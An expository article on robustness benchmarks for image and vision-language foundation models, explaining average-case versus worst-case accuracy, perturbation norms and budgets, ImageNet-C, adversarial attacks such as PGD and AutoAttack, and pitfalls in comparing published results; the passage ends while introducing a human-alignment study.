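# Robustness Benchmarks for Foundation Models: Measuring Worst-Case Performance Under Perturbation

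## Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A robustness benchmark measures how much a machine-learning model's accuracy falls when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. For example, a model that correctly labels a photograph "dog" should still do so after slight blur, heavier JPEG compression or a faint pattern of altered pixels. Researchers call each of these changes a perturbation. To build a benchmark, they decide which perturbations to allow, apply them to test inputs with known answers, and count the model's errors.

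A benchmark can report average-case accuracy, the share of all perturbed inputs that the model gets right, or worst-case accuracy, the share of original inputs on which no allowed perturbation causes an error. The same model can have an average-case accuracy above 95% and a worst-case accuracy near zero.

### Encoders and heads

Early benchmarks tested classifiers trained for one task, such as sorting photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Many systems now start from a foundation model instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term for a model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It also pointed out that every adapted model inherits the foundation model's defects. This is a good reason to test the foundation model itself,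 since one weakness in it may affect many products.

In work on images, the foundation model under test is often an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs then work from the embedding instead of the pixels. CLIP, from OpenAI, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of N image–text pairs and adjusted both encoders so that, in a shared space, the embeddings of the N true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairings pointed apart. CLIP can then classify an image by embedding the name of each category and choosing the category whose embedding is closest to the image's. This method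 matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet examples, without training on any of them.

Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) is an image encoder trained on 142 million images without text. Its largest version turns an image into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet. A small model like this, trained on embeddings for one task, is called a downstream head. CLIP's list of embedded category names does the same job without training. An embedding alone is neither right nor wrong, so the accuracies defined below all measure an encoder and a head together.

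### Three accuracies

Here $f$ is the whole classifier, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are $n$ test inputs with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change the benchmark allows, usually up to a size limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget. The benchmark's designers try to choose $\Delta$ so that the correct label stays correct. The notation $x + \delta$ means the input $x$ after perturbation $\delta$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

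Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Average-case accuracy is the mean over inputs of the mean over perturbations:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|\Delta|}\sum_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

If $\Delta$ is too large to list, testers replace the inner mean with a mean over random draws from $\Delta$, using a sampling rule they fix without looking at the model.

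Robust accuracy, or worst-case accuracy, is the mean over inputs of the minimum over perturbations:

$$\text{robust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model answers correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single failure makes it 0. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) adopted this definition for the public leaderboard of the same name. Robust accuracy is at most average-case accuracy, because a minimum cannot exceed a mean. It is also at most clean accuracy if $\Delta$ includes leaving the input unchanged.

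Suppose a benchmark has 100 images and ten perturbed versions of each. A model fails on exactly one version of each of 40 images and never fails on the other 60. It is correct on 960 of the 1,000 versions, so its average-case accuracy is 96%. Its robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the model is correct on all ten versions, is 60%.

If the same 40 errors all fall on four images, each failing in all ten versions, average-case and robust accuracy are both 96%. The average doesn't measure how the errors are spread over the inputs. It also depends on how many harmless versions the tester includes. With 1,000 versions of each image and one failure on each of 40 different images, the average rises to 99.96% while robust accuracy stays at 60%.

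### Corruption tests and adversarial tests

Most benchmarks belong to one of two families, each suited to a different way of calculating accuracy. Common-corruption tests imitate the damage that images suffer in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known of these, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation images. The types include sensor noise, motion blur, fog, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. Every model is tested on the same 75 combinations of type and severity, with no search for the one that lowers a particular model's accuracy most.

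The score is an average of errors, scaled by difficulty. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so that a hard corruption such as fog would not swamp an easy one such as a change of brightness:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

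The mean of the 15 values is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Better models had lower mCE mostly because they made fewer mistakes on all images, clean or corrupted. The clean error rate was 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 made 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean images and about 77% as many on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first, the gain from AlexNet to ResNet disappeared.

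Foundation models have since improved these averages considerably. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on ImageNet-C with a linear head trained on ordinary ImageNet images and got a corruption score of 28.2, where lower is better. In their comparison, the strongest version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored 45.3. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor has the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared.

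It is hard to tell how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C reflects robustness and how much reflects familiarity with its corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same blur, noise and compression artefacts that ImageNet-C adds. A model trained on such data may therefore have already seen similar corruptions. To address this, they designed six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics built from other small pictures and images cut into bent vertical lines. The scores of nine models pretrained on LAION data had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on the new test, compared with about 10 on older ones. The best model in the study matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory comparison, so the gains on ImageNet-C are probably not all due to familiarity. Still,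 a fixed set of corruptions becomes a less useful test of robustness as training data grows to include them.

Adversarial tests replace the fixed list of perturbations with a search for an allowed one that makes a given model fail on a given input. A search is necessary because there are too many allowed perturbations to try them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can change by up to four in either direction on the usual 0 to 255 scale, there are roughly $9^{150{,}528}$ perturbed versions. A search can miss a perturbation that would make the model fail, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

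The same division appears in work on language models. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates natural disturbances, such as typing errors and altered phrasing, from word substitutions designed to mislead the model.

The type of perturbation and the scoring method are separate choices. An evaluator could compute worst-case accuracy on ImageNet-C by counting an image as correct only if the model recognises it in all 75 corrupted forms. An evaluator could also average accuracy over random changes of the same size as adversarial ones, though this tends to overstate robustness, as early experiments on adversarial examples showed.

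Hendrycks and Dietterich's notation for adversarial robustness can mislead because it puts the minimum outside the average over inputs. Read literally, this means choosing one perturbation for the whole test set. In the example of 100 images, if the 40 failures are spread evenly over the ten versions, each version has an accuracy of 96%, including the worst. Taking the minimum separately for each image gives 60%. Adversarial testing usually uses the per-image minimum, which is the one that fits an attacker who can tailor the change to each image.

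### Where the worst case came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with a tiny change, found by optimisation, that makes a network give a wrong answer. They also made an early measurement of the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy. One small network classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 produced an error rate of 4.3%. Perturbations optimised against this network, with an average size of only 0.065, produced an error rate of 100%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely hits.

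A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If a perturbation can change each input number by at most $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average magnitude $m$, someone who knows the weights can raise the sum by $\varepsilon m n$ by pushing each number in the direction that increases it. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if all weights have the same magnitude, the typical size of their effect is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen perturbation is therefore stronger than a random one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and 388 for the colour image above. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks,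 though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" found that training with random noise did little to protect a digit classifier from adversarial examples. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits before this training and 86.2% or 90.4% after it, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%, at least against the fast one-step attack used in the experiments.

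Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, of a kind that they traced back to the statistician Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs and labels, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the most damaging perturbation of each input. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the model so that even the most damaging perturbation does little harm. A benchmark carries out only the inner maximisation. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the quantity being minimised is the share of inputs on which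 some perturbation produces a wrong answer, which equals one minus robust accuracy.

Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, the networks they trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. By 2021, the best model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. It lost more than a quarter of its accuracy to perturbations that its designers had trained it to withstand.

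### Which number to use

Average accuracy is the right measure when perturbations come from nature or routine handling. A company that wants to know how often its photo search will fail on blurred uploads needs an expected error rate, and a perturbation that occurs once in a billion uploads hardly affects that rate. The average should weight each perturbation by how often it occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each corruption by an approximation of its real-world frequency, but the ImageNet-C score weights all 15 types equally. The score is a sensible basis for comparing models, but it is a weak forecast of accuracy for a camera that is often used in fog and never behind frosted glass.

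Worst-case accuracy is the right measure when someone chooses the input deliberately. Mądry and colleagues had face recognition and malware detection in mind, where a person trying to get past the system has no reason to pick a perturbation at random. With the earlier model, which has 96% average-case and 60% worst-case accuracy, an attacker who picks one version of one image at random succeeds 4% of the time, while an attacker who can try all ten versions succeeds on 40 images out of 100.

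Even without an attacker, the worst case matters if a single failure can do serious harm. Suppose the ten versions are ten lighting conditions, and a vehicle passes each of 100 road signs once in every condition. It will misread 40 of the signs at least once. If one misreading can cause an accident, the worst-case accuracy of 60% describes the system better than the average of 96%.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) calls the average case brittle and the worst case conservative. Training for the worst case usually lowers clean accuracy, and it gives a very rare perturbation in $\Delta$ as much influence as a common one. The paper proposes a measure in between, which ignores a small fraction of perturbations. This seems right for natural variation, but a perturbation's rarity offers little protection against an attacker who can search for rare failures.

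A benchmark that combines several attacks can also report either average or worst-case accuracy. Croce and colleagues recount that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged a defence's results over many attacks, and that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini objected to this, among other things. Averaging can overstate robustness considerably, because an attacker needs only one method that works. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from RobustBench under several measures of perturbation size and reports an average result 11.2 percentage points higher than the result under the worst measure.

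## Which perturbations are allowed, and how large

The worst case depends on what the perturbation set $\Delta$ permits. If every pixel can change freely, an attacker can replace the whole photograph, and no model will keep giving the original answer. If nothing can change, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Most benchmarks use a set between these extremes, defined by a measure of size and a budget $\varepsilon$.

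### Three measures of size

A colour image is a list of $d$ numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Benchmarks usually rescale these from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ changes, and three measures of its size are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

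Mathematicians call such measures norms, although ℓ0 is not strictly one, since doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same. For a chosen norm $p$, the perturbation set is $\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$, usually with the condition that the perturbed numbers stay between 0 and 1.

An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change. An attacker may alter every number in the image, but none by more than $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall length of the perturbation, which can consist of many small changes or a few large ones. An ℓ0 bound limits how many numbers change (or, in some versions, how many pixels) but not by how much, so it permits a few specks of any colour.

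A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three of those numbers by 1, which gives an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 adds a faint pattern over the whole image and has almost the same ℓ2 length, 1.74. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the pattern but not the white pixel, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows the white pixel but not the pattern.

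### The customary budgets

Croce and colleagues set the RobustBench budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. For ImageNet's larger photographs, they chose 4/255 under ℓ∞. They took these values from earlier papers, reasoning that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget.

That reason rules out very large budgets, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 8 and not 6 or 10. Experiments are needed to determine whether people notice such changes or would relabel the image. The customary values are best understood as conventions that let papers compare results, and even these have varied. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) ran some ImageNet tests at 16/255, four times the RobustBench budget, and some CIFAR-10 tests at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, twice the RobustBench budget. A robust accuracy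 therefore means little unless its norm and budget are also reported.

### Comparing budgets across norms and resolutions

If every number in an image changes by the full ℓ∞ budget, the sum inside the ℓ2 formula has $d$ terms of $\varepsilon^2$ each, so the perturbation has length

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The length grows with the size of the image even when the ℓ∞ budget stays fixed:

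| Colour image | Numbers ($d$) | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length of a full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 4/255 | 9.13 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 4/255 | 12.17 |

Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 produces a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is about three and a half times the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 limit evenly can change each number by only about 2.3/255, and one who wants changes of 8/255 can make them to only 254 of the 3,072 numbers. Yet neither perturbation set contains the other, because the ℓ2 limit also allows a change of 0.5 to a single number, far beyond the ℓ∞ limit. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model on the ℓ2 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 82.32%, compared with the 66.56% given earlier for the best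 on the ℓ∞ leaderboard. These figures measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, so the difference between them is not evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

Resolution causes a similar difficulty for encoders, which often come in versions with different input sizes. If an image and its perturbed copy are both enlarged from 224 to 448 pixels a side by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block, they look the same as before and the ℓ∞ distance between them is unchanged, but the ℓ2 distance doubles. A fixed ℓ2 budget therefore restricts the attacker more at higher resolution. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2/255 per color value at 224 pixels but only 1/255 at 448.

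Dong and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the ℓ2 length by $\sqrt{d}$, which gives the typical change per number and stays constant when pixels are copied. Croce and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ budget at 4/255 for every input size because ℓ∞ limits each number separately. They treated a model's resolution as a design choice like any other, but acknowledged that the searches are not fully comparable, since a larger input gives the attacker more numbers to change.

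Another solution is to give all the models the same resolution. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several image encoders in a system that takes 336-pixel images. Two robust versions of CLIP were originally trained at 224 pixels, so Malik and colleagues retrained both at 336 and warned that their results might differ from the published ones. When retraining is too expensive, as it often is for a benchmark with many large encoders, it seems better to define the perturbation on one stored image, before each encoder resizes it. Encoders that shrink the image will then blur away some of the attacker's fine detail, but an attacker who uploads an altered file to a real system faces the same resizing.

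### Floor and ceiling effects

The perturbation budget also has to be set so that the tested models' scores differ. If the budget is so large that every model scores near zero, the benchmark has a floor effect and cannot rank them. A budget so small that every model stays near its clean accuracy causes a ceiling effect, and the ranking is then mostly the same as on clean inputs.

Floor effects are common with foundation models because developers train few of them to resist adversarial perturbations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. When they tried AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses, nearly every model without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy. The mean robustness score was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the attack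 does not reduce accuracy.

For their main results they chose two weaker attacks with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the fast one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated steps in the direction that increases the model's loss and, in its standard form, moves the image back within $\varepsilon$ of the original whenever a step goes too far. The mean score rose to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.11, enough to compare models.

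Some of that spread probably comes from perturbations that the weaker attacks missed. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary classifiers with versions trained using a 600-epoch supervised recipe. The average score rose from 0.12 to 0.47 under the weaker attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. The long recipe seems to have made failures harder to find without removing many of them. Nearly all of the study's comparisons between groups of models pointed the same way under both protocols, so the weaker attacks were adequate for its broad conclusions. They are less suitable for ranking individual models, since the rankings under the two protocols had a correlation of only 0.64.

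The two protocols may also have used different perturbation budgets. Adversarially trained models averaged 0.52 accuracy under the weaker attacks and 0.68 under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a weaker one if both can change the image by the same amount.

A cleaner remedy for a floor effect is to keep the strong attack and reduce $\varepsilon$ until the scores spread out. But for the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues tested, the median perturbation needed to cause an error was about 0.002, or half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an $\varepsilon$ small enough to separate such networks may allow only changes that an attacker could not save in the file.

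### Budgets for vision-language models

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's image embeddings to a language model. They used PGD with six ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 255/255, on 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection. LLaVA's accuracy was 87.4% on clean images, 79.0% at 8/255 and 51.4% at 255/255.

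Malik and colleagues got very different results with a smaller version of LLaVA on 500 questions from the same collection. A 100-step attack, using a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 28.4% at 4/255 and to 26.3% at 8/255. When they attacked with several accepted answers as targets and then attacked the images on which this had failed again at higher numerical precision, accuracy at 8/255 fell to zero on these questions and on the study's three other question sets.

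The result at 255/255 suggests that the search accounts for much of the disagreement, though other differences may also contribute: the two versions of LLaVA have language models of different sizes, and Fox and colleagues accepted partial matches as correct answers. A budget of 255/255 permits any image, including a blank one, so a competent search should bring any model's accuracy close to zero. A score of 51.4% mostly shows that the search failed. Running an attack at this budget is an easy way for testers to check it before they trust its results at small budgets.

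Another check is that robust accuracy cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger perturbation set contains every smaller one. Fox and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and its measured accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. They considered it more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy dropped less at large budgets. That conclusion is weak because the model started at 42.8% on clean images, well below the 75.2% Meta reports, and so had less accuracy to lose.

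The results of Malik and colleagues also show how much the strength of the attack matters at a fixed budget. Under the simpler attack, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 only lowered the score of LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder from 14.0% to 12.5%, averaged over the four question sets. The stronger attack at 8/255 lowered it to 0%. It also revealed a difference between two defended encoders. FARE, one of the robust versions of CLIP, and AdvXL-H, an encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining, both scored about 26% under the simpler attack, but 14.2% and 21.3% under the stronger one. The budget of 8/255 was therefore useful for comparing defended encoders but not undefended ones.

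### Accuracy as a curve

Instead of choosing one budget, a benchmark can plot robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly on input $x$, with $r(x) = 0$ if the model is already wrong. The robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose smallest damaging perturbation lies outside the budget:

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r(x_i) > \varepsilon]$$

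The curve of worst-case accuracy against $\varepsilon$ starts at clean accuracy and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. The other common measures can be computed from it. Accuracy at a fixed budget is the height of the curve at one value of $\varepsilon$, the median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error is the $\varepsilon$ at which the curve passes 50%, and the mean size is the area under the curve.

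Dong and colleagues used two kinds of attack to draw such curves. The first searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the tester then counts how many of the perturbations found are smaller than each $\varepsilon$. The second maximises the damage within a given budget, so the tester repeats the attack on each image, raising or lowering $\varepsilon$ to find the smallest value at which it succeeds. As with any such search, the plotted curve is an upper bound on the true one.

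The accuracy curves of two models can cross as the perturbation budget grows. Dong and colleagues tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT and TRADES. TRADES was more accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). If a benchmark had tested only one of these budgets, the choice of budget would have determined which model ranked higher.

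Two single-number summaries can also rank the same pair of models differently. Under a multi-step attack similar to PGD, a defence called RSE had a median smallest perturbation of 0.018, compared with 0.016 for another called Convex, which makes RSE look slightly better. But at the customary perturbation size of 8/255, RSE was 23.5% accurate and Convex 34.3%. RSE has a much higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 66.3%, but its accuracy falls faster as perturbations grow and drops below Convex's before they reach 8/255.

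The median smallest perturbation can distinguish between models that both score zero accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. In the same experiment, the undefended network and a defence called DeepDefense both scored 0.0% at 8/255, while their medians were 0.002 and 0.001. But a median is insensitive to the images that are hardest to attack. A defence based on JPEG compression and another called ADP both had a median of 0.008, yet at 8/255 the JPEG defence was correct on 3.2% of images and ADP on 12.2%.

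A curve takes longer to compute than a single score. Croce and colleagues reported that evaluating one CIFAR-10 model at one budget took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor. Testers can save some time by starting with the smallest budget, since an image that fails at 2/255 also fails at 4/255 and needs no further attack. The extra computing time seems worthwhile for a public benchmark. Developers who know that only one budget will be tested can train for it, and a curve would at least reveal a model whose robustness collapses just beyond that budget.

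### Changes that norms describe badly

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters it for a viewer, but the stored values along a sharp edge between black and white can change from 0 to 255, the largest possible change under ℓ∞. Norms compare images one value at a time, so they are poor at measuring changes that move content or recolour it consistently.

Designers can define these perturbations by choosing a transformation $T_\theta$, such as a rotation, and a range $\Theta$ for its settings $\theta$, such as angles between −30 and 30 degrees. A model is robust on an input $x$ if it answers correctly on $T_\theta(x)$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. With only one or two settings, testers can come close to the worst case by trying a fine grid of values, which is impossible when every pixel can change separately. Even a few settings can greatly reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling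 Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which shifting only hue and saturation reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for defences against several kinds of attack, includes two freer versions of these edits, one that shifts the colour of individual pixels and one that moves pixels by small distances. It also uses LPIPS, a learned measure that compares two images by their representations inside a neural network. These measures come closer to how people judge similarity, but they also need budgets, and a limit on LPIPS distance is harder to interpret than a limit of eight brightness steps.

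Zimmerli and colleagues set no size limits and relied instead on the picture's meaning staying the same. They tested 36 vision models, including DINOv2 and several versions of CLIP, on six kinds of change: random perturbations, two families of geometric patterns laid over the picture, inserted objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and artistic renderings of the same categories. To check that the meaning was preserved, they showed six people images under one of the strongest patterns, and the people's average accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity. The largest DINOv2 model did best, with an average of 10.3% of its correct answers turning into errors. Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes attacks, but their scores are averages over prepared edits and do not give the worst case for each image.

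### Perturbations unseen in training

A model can resist the perturbations used in its training and little else. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019; later versions list Kaufmann as first author) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test that includes four new attacks and measures robustness to perturbations absent from a model's training. The defences available at the time had little robustness to these perturbations, and Kang and colleagues concluded that the usual ℓ∞ score gives a narrow picture of robustness.

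Dong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations also resisted ℓ2 ones. The two results are compatible if robustness carries over to similar perturbations and weakens as they become less similar. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations both add something to the pixel values, while many of the unforeseen attacks alter an image in other ways.

The fine-tuning experiments of Zimmerli and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers trained three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with geometric patterns over half of the images. The models became more robust to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

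Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to test a defence against perturbations it was not trained to resist. According to Croce and colleagues, Carlini objected to DEEPSEC partly because it did this, and RobustBench deliberately matches its perturbation sets to those used in training. Matching them is reasonable for checking a researcher's claim, since someone who proposes a defence against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 does not claim that it resists rotations. A broader test is more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because attackers can use perturbations outside the set its developers chose.

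With foundation models, it is harder to say which perturbations count as unseen, because the training data may already contain similar changes, as with the corruptions in LAION images discussed earlier. A test also becomes less useful after publication, since developers can add any published attack to the next round of training.

### Combining several sets

Testers can guard against narrow robustness by testing several perturbation sets and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The combined score cannot exceed the lowest of the separate scores, and it may be much lower. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 60% against ℓ∞ changes and 60% against rotations. Its combined score is 60% if it fails on the same images in both tests, but only 20% if it fails on entirely different images in each. Because the separate scores are the same in both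 cases, testers need to record results image by image.

This combination is the union of the sets, so an attacker picks one kind of change for each image. Some researchers also apply several changes to the same image, such as a rotation together with shifts in hue and contrast, which makes the set larger. A model may classify an image correctly after each change alone but fail when the changes are applied together. The limits are also harder to justify in this case, because edits that are each harmless may together hide the object.

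Broader tests bring back the floor effect. *MultiRobustBench* uses nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and a worst-case score over all 180 combinations can depend almost entirely on the few strongest. The score also depends on how the designers match limits across attack types, and there is no natural conversion between degrees of rotation and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. If the rotation limit is too generous, the combined score mostly measures robustness to rotation.

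Averaging over the sets avoids the floor, but the result then depends on how many variants the designers include. Zimmerli and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging within each of their six categories and then across categories, so that a category with many variants did not count for more, though the choice of categories still matters. *MultiRobustBench* publishes separate average-case and worst-case rankings. Showing the accuracy for each set alongside both would let readers see which kind of change causes a low score and leave out the sets that do not apply to the system they have in mind.

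## Imperceptibility and whether the answer still holds

The usual perturbation budgets are based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too faint for a person to notice, so a photograph of a horse is still a photograph of a horse. This assumption conflates three properties that can each occur without the other two: being small under a norm, being unnoticed by a person, and being label-preserving, which means that the original correct answer is still correct.

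Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. The change is small under ℓ0, but a person can see it, and "3" is no longer the correct answer. If someone erased one face near the back of a crowd photograph, few viewers would notice, but some pixels would change by almost the full range, and the old count of people in the picture would be wrong. A change can also be large and obvious without changing the answer. The geometric patterns that Zimmerli and colleagues laid over photographs are hard to miss, yet people still recognised the objects underneath.

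Robust accuracy depends only on label preservation. Its formula compares the model's answer on $x + \delta$ with the original label $y$ of $x$. This assumes that $O(x + \delta) = O(x)$ for every $\delta$ in the perturbation set, where $O(x)$ is the answer people would give on seeing $x$.

Checking directly whether the original label still fits each perturbed image would take a lot of labeling. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and an attack produces a different perturbed copy of each one for every model, so a leaderboard of 50 models would need 500,000 new labels, and more each time someone improved the attack. If people can't see the change, the original label still applies. Benchmarks therefore use a small norm as a proxy for imperceptibility, and imperceptibility as a proxy for an unchanged answer.

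A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, cites an experiment in which people detected adversarial images with small perturbation budgets 85.4% of the time. Detection alone doesn't make the labels wrong, since a person can notice a faint pattern over a horse and still recognize the horse. But whether people notice a perturbation depends on viewing conditions as well as $\varepsilon$. Someone who compares two images side by side will notice more than someone who glances at one of them.

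Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, judged a norm by how reliably images that are close under it share a label, rather than by whether changes are imperceptible. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, he found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart under ℓ2. Turning a digit's black background dark grey and its white strokes light grey changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 and leaves the digit readable, but this change has an ℓ2 length of 8.4. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the grey copy of the 7 therefore also allows the 9. ℓ∞ correctly places the grey copy closer, at 0.3, than the other digit, at 0.996. Goodfellow added that ℓ0 and ℓ1 do better on other examples, so no norm is best in every case.

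### People misread attacked images too

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether all the errors behind a robust accuracy of 70% come from the model, as readers will probably assume. The study used CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network of 366 million parameters was adversarially trained on real CIFAR-10 images and 500 million synthetic ones from image generators. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, where the previous best was 71.07%.

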